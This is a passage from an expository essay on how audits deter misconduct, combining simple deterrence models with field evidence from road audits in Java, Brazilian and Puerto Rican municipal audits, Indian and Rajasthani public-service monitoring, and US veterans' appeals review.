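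A yearly audit requirement fixes the audit rate at 1 but doesn't fix the detection rate. With a fine of 50 and a gain of 10, auditors would still need to find more than a fifth of breaches to deter them. If auditors can save money by looking less carefully when they expect to find nothing, the same inspection game recurs, with thoroughness in place of audit frequency. A binding scheme therefore has to cover what auditors do during the visit as well as how often they come.

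One advantage of discretion is that auditors can use what they know. In a scheme the economist Winston Harrington modelled in 1988, the regulator moves violators into a group that faces more frequent inspections and heavier fines. The prospect of being moved there adds to the penalty for a first breach, so the regulator can deter many organisations with few inspections. This is compatible with commitment if the regulator announces the rule for moving between groups and sticks to it.

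### What auditees believe

An auditee acts on its perceived audit risk, and it gets new evidence about that risk each year. If the factory's manager thinks the regulator is equally likely to be strict, auditing half of all factories a year, or lax, auditing a tenth, the perceived audit rate is 30%. This is below the 40% needed, so the manager skips the safety check.

If auditors arrive, the manager should now think a strict regulator five times as likely as a lax one, because a strict one visits five times as often. The perceived audit rate rises from 30% to 43%, and the factory complies. After one year without an audit, it falls to 39% and the manager goes back to skipping the check, even though the regulator has not changed. If no auditor had come that first year, the perceived rate would have dropped from 30% to 24%.

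The exact numbers depend on the manager's starting beliefs, and a manager with long experience of the regulator would revise those beliefs less. The example shows how specific deterrence can fade even when the manager remembers past audits. General deterrence can also occur, since an audit of the factory next door is evidence about the same regulator.

An audit can also lower the perceived risk of being caught. If the regulator works through a list in order, managers at a factory that has just been visited can reasonably feel safe for a while. A manager whose breach the auditors missed also has reason to think the detection rate is lower. By the same arithmetic as before, a manager who thought it equally likely that auditors find half of all breaches or a tenth would lower their estimate of the detection rate from 30% to 24% after one miss. After a series of shallow audits, auditees could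 conclude that they have little to fear.

Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) give the example of a property developer who is unsure whether a tax treatment is legal. If the tax authority audits the developer and accepts the treatment, the developer can safely use it for years afterwards. More frequent audits therefore raise the chance of a reward as well as of a penalty, which makes them a "mixed blessing" as a deterrent.

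Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory, with participants moving between two groups that had different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, which they attribute to limits on how well people calculate. An audit rate below the threshold will therefore probably deter some auditees, and a rate above it will not deter them all.

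### Random or scheduled visits

Regular audits can still be unpredictable. For example, an auditor can commit to visiting 41% of factories a year but choose the dates at random.

Surprise matters most when an auditee can quickly hide a breach or fix it temporarily. In *Endogenous Inspectability*, Heyes (1994) discusses how a firm can make itself harder to inspect, for example by keeping "sanitised areas" of a plant just for inspectors to see. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* starts from the intuition that surprise visits are especially useful against such avoidance. Field evidence suggests that auditees do respond to the timing of inspections. In *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), fish vendors hid illegal sales more often when frequent inspections followed a predictable timetable, and Gandhi, Olenski and Shi report in *Predictably Unpredictable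 Inspections* that American nursing homes slackened after each inspection.

However, scheduled visits are not always worse than random ones. Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* models how to keep someone working on a long project when inspections are costly. Predictable inspections are best if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Factory safety and honest book-keeping seem closer to preventing breakdowns, so this result favours random visits for most of what auditors check. But in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), where the auditee is also asked to report its own lapses, inspections at fixed times achieve the greatest possible compliance. A schedule also does less harm when the auditee cannot quickly fix problems before a visit, as when a village has built a road too thin.

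When auditors are scarce, concentrating them can increase compliance. With 25 audits for 100 factories, the audit rate is 0.25 and no factory complies. If the regulator picks 50 factories by lottery and tells them that half will be audited, those 50 face a rate of 0.5 and comply. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that intermittent bursts of intense policing can be the best policy for a similar reason, and find support in Belgian data on speeding.

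A temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect. Olken considers a case where officials are harder to catch when corruption is widespread, because the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. With the earlier bribe of 10 and a job worth 40 more than the alternative, officials take bribes if more than 80% of their colleagues do and refuse them if fewer do. Once a crackdown has pushed the share below 80%, it can end and officials will still be better off refusing bribes.

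### What an audit may crowd out

Most auditees have several tasks, and an audit usually covers only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a theory of incentives in which rewarding an easily measured task draws effort away from the others, if effort on one leaves less for the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to foster curiosity and teach clear writing. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to pay a fixed wage than to reward performance on any particular task.

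Suppose a benefit office has 100 spare staff hours a month, which it splits evenly between double-checking decisions and helping applicants with their forms. Each activity has diminishing returns, modelled here by setting its value to the square root of the hours spent on it. The total value is 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14. The ministry then starts auditing decisions only, and the office moves 30 hours from helping applicants to double-checking. The value of double-checking rises by 26%, to 8.94, and the auditor would report a clear improvement. But the value of helping applicants falls to 4.47, so the total drops by 5%, to 13.41.

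The loss depends on the office having a fixed number of hours. If staff were idle before, or if the audit prompts managers to hire, the extra checking need not take time from other work. A ministry can also give the two tasks to different people, which is close to Holmström and Milgrom's advice on designing jobs. Or it can keep the subject of each audit secret until the auditors arrive, though this lowers the chance that any one subject is audited. If the factory in the earlier example faces one audit a year on a subject drawn at random from two, each subject has an audit rate of 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4. With three subjects the rate is 0.33, and the factory has no reason to comply on any of them.

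The other main objection is that monitoring can weaken people's own desire to do right. Let *m* measure the guilt or lost self-respect that an auditee would feel after a breach. The auditee then complies when *pqF* + *m* > *g*. An official with *m* = 12 and *g* = 10 complies without any audit. Suppose the ministry introduces audits at a rate of 0.1, with the same detection rate and fine as for the factory, which adds an expected penalty of 2.5. If the official resents the distrust, or comes to see the fine as the price of a breach, *m* might fall to 6. The sum is then 8.5, and the official starts to cheat. An audit rate of 0.4 would raise the sum to 16 and restore compliance, so audits in this model do the most harm when they are weak and applied to people who already comply.

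The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections increased, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. However, the fine was small and certain, unlike the penalty after most audits, and the centres did not tell parents that lateness was wrong when they introduced it.

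The objection is stronger where there is more goodwill to lose. Cason and Gangadharan note that many firms obey environmental and safety rules even though audits are rare and penalties low, which might reflect conscience or an exaggerated fear of being caught. A company whose competitors profit from cutting corners probably has less goodwill to lose than a nurse or a village head. Audits can also protect goodwill, because honest people may stop making an effort if they see cheats go unpunished.

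### Mistakes that a threat cannot prevent

The reasoning so far assumes that a breach is a choice. A clerk who sincerely misreads the rule on lodgers' rent isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a larger penalty won't correct the misreading. The prospect of an audit can reduce carelessness, because people can choose to take more care, as the students did when they expected an audit of their vouchers. It can also reduce ignorance when an office suspects it has misunderstood a rule, because the office then has a reason to pay for training or advice. An office that is confident in its misreading won't seek either.

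Of the 50 breaches in a benefit office, perhaps 15 are deliberate shortcuts, 15 are slips and 20 come from a rule that nobody there understands. Even a perfect deterrent might then remove only the 30 shortcuts and slips. If an evaluation found that breaches had fallen by 60%, deterrence would already be at full strength, and the ministry would gain nothing more by raising the fine.

Punishing mistakes that people cannot avoid also has drawbacks. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish strict liability, which punishes anyone who causes harm, from fault-based liability, which punishes only those who fell short of a standard of behaviour. Under a strict rule, an auditee that cannot reduce its error rate may give up the activity or put its effort into hiding the errors. A fault-based rule spares those who took reasonable care, but the auditor must judge how much care was reasonable, which is harder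 than counting errors.

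## Do audits make local officials steal less?

If the models are right, officials who expect an audit should steal less, provided the auditors can catch them and the penalty is serious. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road. He chose by lottery which villages would face an audit, told them before work began, and measured the missing money himself. Larger studies followed in Brazil and Puerto Rico, but they had to rely on the auditors' findings.

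### Building a road in Java

The roads were part of a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government normally spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired workers and covered an existing dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The team could steal by agreeing with a supplier to bill for rocks that never arrived, or by charging the project for work that villagers had done for free.

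The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% in 283 villages and left it at 4% in the other 325. He chose whole subdistricts by lottery, because officials who heard that auditors were coming to the next village might have expected a visit too.

Villages in the audit group learned that they would be audited at a planning meeting, after the programme had settled their budgets but before they had bought anything. The agency confirmed this by letter about two months later. In early 2004, during construction, auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict to show that the audits would happen. They audited all 283 villages that September and presented the results at open village meetings.

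Olken's engineers came between May and August, when the roads were complete but the final audits had not started. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in every road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken used this evidence to estimate what each road should have cost, and defined missing spending as the gap between that estimate and the cost the village reported. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure how much would seem to be missing when nothing had been stolen. The villagers did not know about the survey until the surveyors arrived.

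On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The share was 27.7% in villages without an announced audit and 19.2% in villages with one, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, or 31%. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 17 points, and one of Olken's alternative calculations gives a difference of only 4.8 points. But when the estimate includes smaller structures such as culverts, the difference is 9.1 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. Olken summarizes the effect as "about eight percentage points".

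This is the best evidence for implied oversight in any public body. Roughly three-quarters of the villages in the audit group had not yet seen an auditor when the engineers arrived, and Olken found no significant difference between them and the villages that had. So the threat of an audit seems to have reduced the theft, rather than anything the auditors corrected. The change came mainly from what villages spent on the road rather than what they reported, which suggests they did more than improve their paperwork, although that breakdown is not statistically significant.

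### Why almost a fifth was still missing

Villages in the audit group were certain to be audited, yet almost 20% of their money was still missing. Some of this may be ordinary waste that the test roads did not capture, but the other two terms of the deterrence condition, the detection rate and the penalty, probably explain most of it.

The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules and 17% had too few receipts. In one village the auditors found no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but does not prove theft.

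The auditors gave better marks for administration to villages where less money was missing, so they were not simply incompetent or corrupt. But they rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution, and village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case. An official who stole was more likely to have to return the money in public, or to lose the next election, than to be prosecuted. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. This suggests that audits deter more when officials have more to lose, although the lottery did not assign the election dates.

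Getting more villagers to attend public meetings reduced theft much less than audits did. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the building team had to account for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Theft of wages fell, apparently because workers came to defend their own pay, but theft of materials, which made up most of the budget, did not, since no single villager had much to gain from checking them.

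The audits also seem to have replaced some of the theft with jobs for relatives. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These differences are large, given that only 30% of surveyed households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not the workers' family ties, so giving jobs to relatives was a safer way to profit from the project.

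A more innocent explanation is that officials who feared the auditors wanted a good road and trusted their relatives to build it. Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but he calls the evidence suggestive. Either way, the jobs were worth less to officials than the money they gave up, or they would have handed out more jobs before.

An audit cost $335 per village and prevented about $468 of theft. Olken puts the net benefit at about $245 after counting the longer life of the road and the cost of raising taxes. A lower audit rate might have been even better value, because the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the number of audits while the deterrent effect may level off. Olken tested only rates of 4% and 100%, so he couldn't tell.

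### A one-year threat in Brazil

Brazil provides evidence on a smaller increase. In 2003 its federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each municipality, checking accounts and visiting schools, clinics and building sites. The CGU publishes the reports and sends them to prosecutors and the police.

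*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports an experiment that the CGU ran on top of this programme. In May 2009 the CGU drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised their annual audit rate to 25%, while the rate for the other 5,400 or so municipalities stayed at about 5%. In May 2010 the auditors visited 30 municipalities from each group. The researchers also included 60 more municipalities from the low-risk group, which the CGU had audited in March.

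The threat of an audit reduced corruption in procurement, the buying of goods and services. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower in the high-risk municipalities, and the share of audited money involved in corruption was about 10 points lower. Most of the improvement was in purchases where officials could restrict who bid, for instance by inviting only certain firms. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change.

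The same threat had no measurable effect on health services. Patients in both groups complained that they could not see a doctor or that the clinic was shut during opening hours. It also had no effect on fraud in Bolsa Família, a programme that pays poor families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school.

Zamboni and Litschig explain the three results by differences in penalties and proof. A procurement official who breaks the rules can go to prison, and the law requires a document at every step, so an audit produces evidence that a court can use. A doctor who misses work can at worst lose the job, and proving the absence comes down to the patient's word against the clinic's. Families on Bolsa Família mostly followed the rules already, probably because their neighbours and the local administrators can see how many children they have and roughly how well they live, so an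 audit adds little scrutiny. These results fit the deterrence condition, but three activities are too few to test the explanation properly.

Unlike Olken's experiment, this one relies on the auditors' findings to measure corruption, which is a weakness. Mayors who knew about the higher risk may simply have hidden corruption better, moved it to locally raised money, which the CGU does not audit, or postponed it until the year was over. The 10-point figure also does not measure money stolen, because when the auditors did not state an amount, the researchers counted all the money covered by an inspection if any part of it showed corruption.

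### What a past audit changes

By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some had been audited more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others from the same lottery and state that had been audited before. The auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

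This result is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the audited money in Brazil went missing. If the amount stolen fell in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, a past audit reduced that share to about 27.6%, a drop of about 2.4 percentage points.

| | Java | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between the groups | Certain audit instead of a 4% chance | A past audit |
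| Money missing in the comparison group | 27.7% | about 30% |
| Money missing in the other group | 19.2% | about 27.6% |
| Fall in percentage points | 8.5 | about 2.4 |
| Fall as a share of the original | 31% | about 8% |

The Brazilian effect is smaller partly because the two groups faced much the same risk of another audit. If anything, a municipality that had just been audited was less likely to be audited again for a while, since the rules exempted it from the next few lotteries. Mayors did not know the true odds, which would have given them no reason to become more honest after an audit. The CGU held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget, and the chance of an audit during a four-year term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% across states. Avis and colleagues interpret the result to mean that mayors who had been through an audit came to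 think another one more likely and changed their behavior, although the actual risk had not risen.

A past audit could also reduce corruption without changing anybody's beliefs, if voters used the report to replace a corrupt mayor with an honest one. To rule this out, the researchers looked at mayors audited twice in one term, before voters could replace them. Corruption in their municipalities was 12.7% lower than in municipalities without a past audit, so a change of mayor cannot be the main explanation.

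The researchers could not entirely exclude the possibility that mayors had instead learned what auditors look for and hidden their corruption better, but they found no shift between the common types of corruption, such as embezzlement and inflated invoices. Auditors also did not find less corruption when they returned to the same areas of spending. The CGU varied which areas it examined, so a mayor could not easily tell where it would be safe to steal.

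### Prison or the ballot box

To find out which penalty the mayors feared, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a mayor who weighs the gains from corruption against the risks of prosecution and of losing an election. They fitted it to the data on corruption and re-election, then used it to calculate how much more the mayors would steal if audits had no effect on prosecution, and how much more if audits had no effect on what voters know.

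In this model, 72% of the reduction comes from legal costs, 28% from mayors' fear of the voters, and less than 1% from voters choosing better mayors. The legal share includes other costs outside elections, such as a damaged reputation, which cannot be estimated separately in this model. In the 2016 working paper, the same researchers put the non-electoral share at 94%, so the split depends heavily on the model's design. The ranking was the same in both versions.

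There is direct evidence that the legal threat was real. An audit made a later police operation or conviction of the mayor about 20% more likely, and the effect was concentrated in municipalities with their own court. In March 2010 the police arrested the mayor of Satubinha, in the north-east, after the CGU found that he had diverted money from 23 contracts. According to a local activist's blog, the mayor of a neighbouring town left in a small plane when the radio reported the arrest. Senior officials below the mayor seem to have had less to fear. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that these officials stayed in office after an audit even when the evidence of corruption was strong.

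Using the model, the researchers also estimate that raising the audit rate by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, would cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last term. They warn that these figures depend on what they assumed about mayors' beliefs before the programme began.

### Less corruption, but no better management

The CGU's auditors record mismanagement, such as wrongly completed forms and badly stored food or medical equipment, separately from corruption. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that a past audit reduced mismanagement. They estimated a fall of about 2%, with a confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 6% rise, so an effect as large as the one on corruption is still possible.

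Homewood and colleagues propose outside reviews of AI companies' safety frameworks. Much of what reviewers would check has more to do with good management than with honesty, such as whether staff ran a test on time, documented the result and sent it to the right person. The Brazilian evidence that audits deter theft does not show that audits would improve this kind of management.

Mismanagement may have continued because it carried no penalty. In Brazil, legal action was more likely in municipalities with more corruption, but not in those with more mismanagement. Officials may also have lacked the staff or training to do better. Half of the Javanese villages had a faulty ledger even though officials there had known for months that auditors would read it.

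The evidence on corruption applies better to deliberate breaches, such as skipping a safety test to release a product sooner, as long as the auditor can prove what happened and someone then penalizes it.

### Audits before and after elections

Puerto Rico's comptroller has audited the island's 78 municipalities in a fixed order since the 1950s. The law provides for an audit every two years, but the office lacks the resources, so audits come three to six years apart. Whether a report appears shortly before or shortly after an election therefore doesn't depend on how corrupt the municipality is.

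In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) compared the two groups and found considerably less corruption where the report was due before the election, about 67% less according to Zamboni and Litschig's summary of the study. Every municipality in the comparison was audited, so the difference reflects the effect of publishing the results while voters can still act on them, which increases the penalty for a bad report, rather than the effect of auditing itself. Mayors also knew in advance when their reports were due, because the order of the audits was public and decades old.

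The improvement did not last. In the next round of audits, corruption was no lower in the municipalities where a report had come out before the election, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters pick politicians who respond to incentives but remain corruptible. Such a mayor behaves well when a report is due before an election, and has less reason to when the next one is due afterwards. But in Brazil, Avis and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long ago the last audit had been. One possible reason is that a Brazilian mayor could never rule out an audit in the next few years.

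The two studies also differ on which penalty matters most. Punishment by voters was decisive in Puerto Rico but mattered less than punishment by the courts in Brazil. This may be because mayors can serve any number of terms in Puerto Rico but only two in a row in Brazil, so many Brazilian mayors cannot run for re-election.

### Why did neighbours react differently?

In Brazil, general deterrence seems to have worked where there were local media. For each neighbouring municipality that had been audited, corruption was 7.5% lower in municipalities with a local AM radio station and 10.4% lower in those with local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media. This supports their view that audits work by changing beliefs, since it is hard to see how else local media would make a difference. The 8% figure is also probably too low, because nearby audits had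 deterred officials in some of the comparison municipalities too.

In Puerto Rico, by contrast, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, found that corruption rose in a municipality when its neighbours had audits before an election. The size of the increase varies within and between drafts of the paper. For a municipality where two-thirds of the neighbours had such an audit, the abstract of the February 2023 draft gives a rise of 30%. Its introduction gives 10% for all corruption, 34% for corruption by mayors and their deputies, and 51% for mayors and deputies who had served more than one term. By July the paper had been retitled *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), and its abstract gives 51% for all mayors and deputies.

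The proposed explanation is that mayors care what other mayors think of them. Where most mayors are corrupt, an honest one earns respect for standing out. If audits then make neighbouring mayors more honest, honesty earns less respect, and the mayor has less reason to resist temptation. Where most mayors are honest, more honesty among the neighbours gives a mayor more reason to stay honest, because a thief stands out more as thieves become rarer. Puerto Rico fits the first case, since 64% of the audits there revealed corruption.

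The increase was greatest among long-serving mayors, whose re-election depends less on any one audit and who may therefore care more about their peers. The paper argues that this does not fit the obvious alternative explanation, that corrupt business moved across the municipal border.

The theory does not easily explain the results from Brazil. Corruption was also very common there, with auditors finding 2.5 corrupt acts for every inspection order, so the same norms should have pushed neighbouring municipalities towards more corruption too. Bobonis and colleagues suggest that Brazil differed because its programme was new and mayors still had a lot to learn about it. Puerto Rico's mayors had been audited on a fixed schedule for decades, so they learned nothing about their own risk from an audit next door. This explains well why corruption did not fall in municipalities next to audited ones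 in Puerto Rico. It is much less certain that norms made it rise, especially with only 78 municipalities to study.

Among Olken's villages without an announced audit, distance from the nearest audited village made no difference. The nearest audited villages were all in other subdistricts, and village officials rarely talk to people there. So far, audits have deterred neighbours only where they heard about the audits and learned something new about their own risk.

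### Did public services get better?

Residents presumably want better schools and clinics as well as less theft. Kömel (2023), in *Monitoring and Delivering*, looked for such improvements after the Brazilian audits and mostly found none. Test scores, school buildings, hospital procedures and several municipal services were no better in audited municipalities than elsewhere.

The exception was the dropout rate in municipal primary and middle schools, which fell by 0.37 percentage points, or 10% of its average level. That is about one fewer dropout per school every two years. The rate fell most where the auditors had found many irregularities and where many families depended on Bolsa Família, whose payments require regular school attendance. Kömel suggests that audits improve a service only if corruption was harming it, auditors can see the harm, the service depends on a government that is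 accountable for it, and the municipality can change it within about four years. At least the last condition does not hold for test scores.

The dropout result could be due to chance, since Kömel tested many outcomes and found an effect on only one. A 2021 study by Gonzales found no significant effect on dropout rates. Kömel attributes the difference to the years covered and the statistical method.

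Even if audits left services unchanged, they could have made them cheaper. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, found that municipalities audited in the first two years of the programme later employed about 6% fewer people for the same level of services. They also made about 12% fewer appointments without a competitive exam, which a mayor can give to supporters. Both changes lasted at least four or five years. In Java, by contrast, relatives got more of the jobs, perhaps because auditors there examined a single road, while the Brazilian auditors examined a municipality's spending in general. But Gonzales found that municipalities hired more staff after later audits, so the saving may have been limited to the early years.

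Audits may have made some services worse. Kömel cites research by Guilherme Lichand and co-authors which found that Brazil's audits reduced financial malpractice in health care, but that health indicators deteriorated and the number of hospital beds fell. Officials may have bought less because they were afraid of breaking purchasing rules. Using a somewhat different method, Kömel found no change in the number of beds.

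## Do routine reviews improve everyday decisions in public services?

Most failures in public services are everyday lapses rather than thefts, such as a payment that doesn't reach a farmer, a nurse who stays at home, or a judge who gives poor reasons for refusing a disability pension. Past audits in Brazil reduced corruption but had no measurable effect on mismanagement. Experiments elsewhere show that the prospect of a check can improve ordinary work, but several common kinds of review seem to achieve very little.

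### Calling the farmers

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers to buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. The state gave the job to 498 agricultural officers, most of them responsible for one subdistrict of about 20 villages. An officer held one meeting in each village, and farmers who missed it had to collect their cheque from the subdistrict office, with signatures from two officials. How many farmers got their money therefore depended partly on how well the officer advertised the meeting, how long it lasted and whether anyone followed up.

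For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the state government to pick 122 of these officers by lottery. Six days before the first village meetings, the state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. It would ask whether and when the farmers had received their cheques, and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would then get a report with a performance rating. The government told the other 376 officers nothing about the scheme.

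The researchers measured the results from bank records of which cheques farmers had cashed, so an officer could not improve the figures by coaching farmers on what to tell the call centre. The threat of calls raised the share of farmers who got their money by 1.3 percentage points, from 83%. This small increase cut the number of unpaid farmers by 7.8%, and about 17,800 more people were paid. The share who got the money before the monsoon rose by 2.4 points, from 69%. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer.

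This was implied oversight, as in Olken's Javanese villages. The reports went out in July, after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The gap between the two groups of officers opened soon after the announcement and did not change once the reports arrived, so the officers can't have been responding to the reports' contents.

The ratings had no formal link to pay or postings. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that officers wanted to compare well with their peers or feared a reprimand. If so, a mild penalty can meet the deterrence condition when the extra effort required is also small.

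There was also no sign that officers shifted their effort towards farmers whom the call centre might reach. The government had phone numbers for only 61% of the farmers, but the improvement was about the same for those with and without a listed number, perhaps because a well-run village meeting serves everyone who comes.

The researchers think the effect could be larger in other services, because the government was already watching this one closely. Officers recorded each cheque they handed out, and an election was approaching. But the experiment covered one round of payments, so the officers had no time to find out whether a bad rating would have consequences for them.

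### Excusing the nurses

Nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan had much longer to test their monitors. Village health centres there were supposed to open six days a week, but a 2003 survey found them closed 56% of the time. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) studied an attempt by Seva Mandir, a local charity, and the district government to reduce these closures.

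The nurses had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day with a password-protected clock. From February 2006, a nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

Seva Mandir monitored 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres on Mondays, when all nurses had to be at their centre, and left 39 similar centres unmonitored. The researchers measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits.

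| Period | Monitored nurses present on Mondays | Unmonitored nurses present on Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The size of the early gap is uncertain because visits to the unmonitored centres started only in September. But attendance clearly declined later, and by July 2007 the monitored nurses were present on only about 25% of Mondays, less often than the unmonitored ones. In a second experiment, on temporary nurses at centres with two nurses, attendance also improved greatly at first, but the improvement had disappeared by the end.

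The official records showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly doing other work such as a survey, and more days with a broken clock, but no more absences. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. The nurses' supervisors, who were responsible for checking the exempt days, either handed out the excuses or let the nurses invent them. Very few nurses lost pay in the later months, although the penalties remained in the rules.

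Banerjee and colleagues think the local health officials gave in because they had to face the nurses' complaints. The head of the district had proposed the penalties, so making the scheme ineffective was easier than the embarrassment of cancelling it openly. Patients did not object, since most of them already went to private practitioners or traditional healers. Even in the months when more nurses came to work, the number of patients did not rise.

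The clock audited attendance every Monday and at first detected absences well. The scheme failed because the expected penalty fell almost to zero. While the threat of penalties was credible, the nurses responded to it, and they came to work more often even on days when nobody monitored them.

Officials in Telangana responded to a rating that carried no formal penalty, yet nurses in Udaipur ignored a threat of suspension. One difference is that the Telangana officials had to make an extra effort for only a few weeks, while the nurses had to give up free days for as long as they held the job. The other is that Telangana's most senior agricultural official announced the monitoring in person, whereas in Udaipur the officials who had to apply the penalties wanted to get rid of them.

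### What counts as an error

A reviewer can easily tell whether a nurse is at work, but judging whether a legal decision is sound takes another lawyer, and lawyers may use different standards.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits, mostly disability payments. About 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, and in 2018 they decided 85,288. A veteran who loses can appeal to an independent court, which can reverse the decision or send the case back for the Board to reconsider.

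In 1998 the Board set up its own quality review, a form of internal audit. A team of experienced attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions, about 5% for most of the period, and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. The judge could then correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this random selection as a natural experiment, with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Veterans did not appeal less often in the reviewed cases, and the court did not reject fewer of those decisions. Both should have fallen if the reviewers were catching mistakes. The sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to have hidden a substantial improvement.

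The reviewers overlooked most of what the court objected to. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it in the same decisions. When veterans appealed a decision that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court reversed it or sent it back three-quarters of the time. (This does not mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were faulty, because veterans with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal.)

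The Board's reviewers and the court were applying different standards. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, Curda (2023) explains that the reviewers look only for "undebatable" errors, because they must respect the judges' discretion. The chief and most of the team have to agree that something is an error before they can tell the judge, who is free to ignore them. The court often sends a case back because the Board has not explained its findings adequately. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so a decision can easily pass the review and fail in court. Over the three years that Curda examined, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

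The Board had a reason to keep its standard lenient, because every error the reviewers recorded lowered the review's "accuracy rate", which the Board reported to Congress and the public as 91% to 95%. Ho and colleagues, including David Ames, who had run the review office, conclude from internal records that the programme's failure to reduce errors was "likely by design". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy, which amounts to audit washing by an internal auditor.

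But this natural experiment tests whether reviewers corrected errors, and provides little evidence on whether the prospect of review made judges more careful. The reviewers picked cases after the judges had prepared their drafts, so every draft had faced the same chance of review. Any extra care would have improved the reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Measuring deterrence would require a group of judges whom the Board had exempted from review in advance.

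Even so, the review probably deterred very little. It covered 5% of drafts, and reviewers noticed at most a sixth of the defective reasoning that the court would have found, so a particular defect had less than a 1% chance of being noticed. If it was, the judge received a memo and could disregard it. Judges risked more by working too slowly. They had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of evidence, and one told the researchers that the choice was between integrity and staying employed. A stricter review might have made such a judge more anxious without providing the time to write a better decision.

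### Feedback for doctors

The programme at the Board told judges about errors in individual cases. In health care, reviewers more often measure a professional's work across many patients and show that professional how it compares with a target. Researchers call this "audit and feedback". A doctor might learn that they prescribe antibiotics for colds twice as often as their colleagues.

*Audit and feedback* (2025), by Noah Ivers and a large international team, is the latest review of such programmes from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It covers 292 randomised studies, far more than exist for any other kind of audit discussed here. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias, and only 9% took place in low- or middle-income countries.

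Earlier Cochrane reviews had supported the practice, so the new one also looked at which kinds of feedback have the most effect. According to OHRI, a research institute in Ottawa whose members contributed to the review, feedback works better when it gives people figures on their own work instead of their team's and targets an area with plenty of room for improvement. It also helps to involve respected colleagues, present the feedback in several ways and compare people with the top performers.

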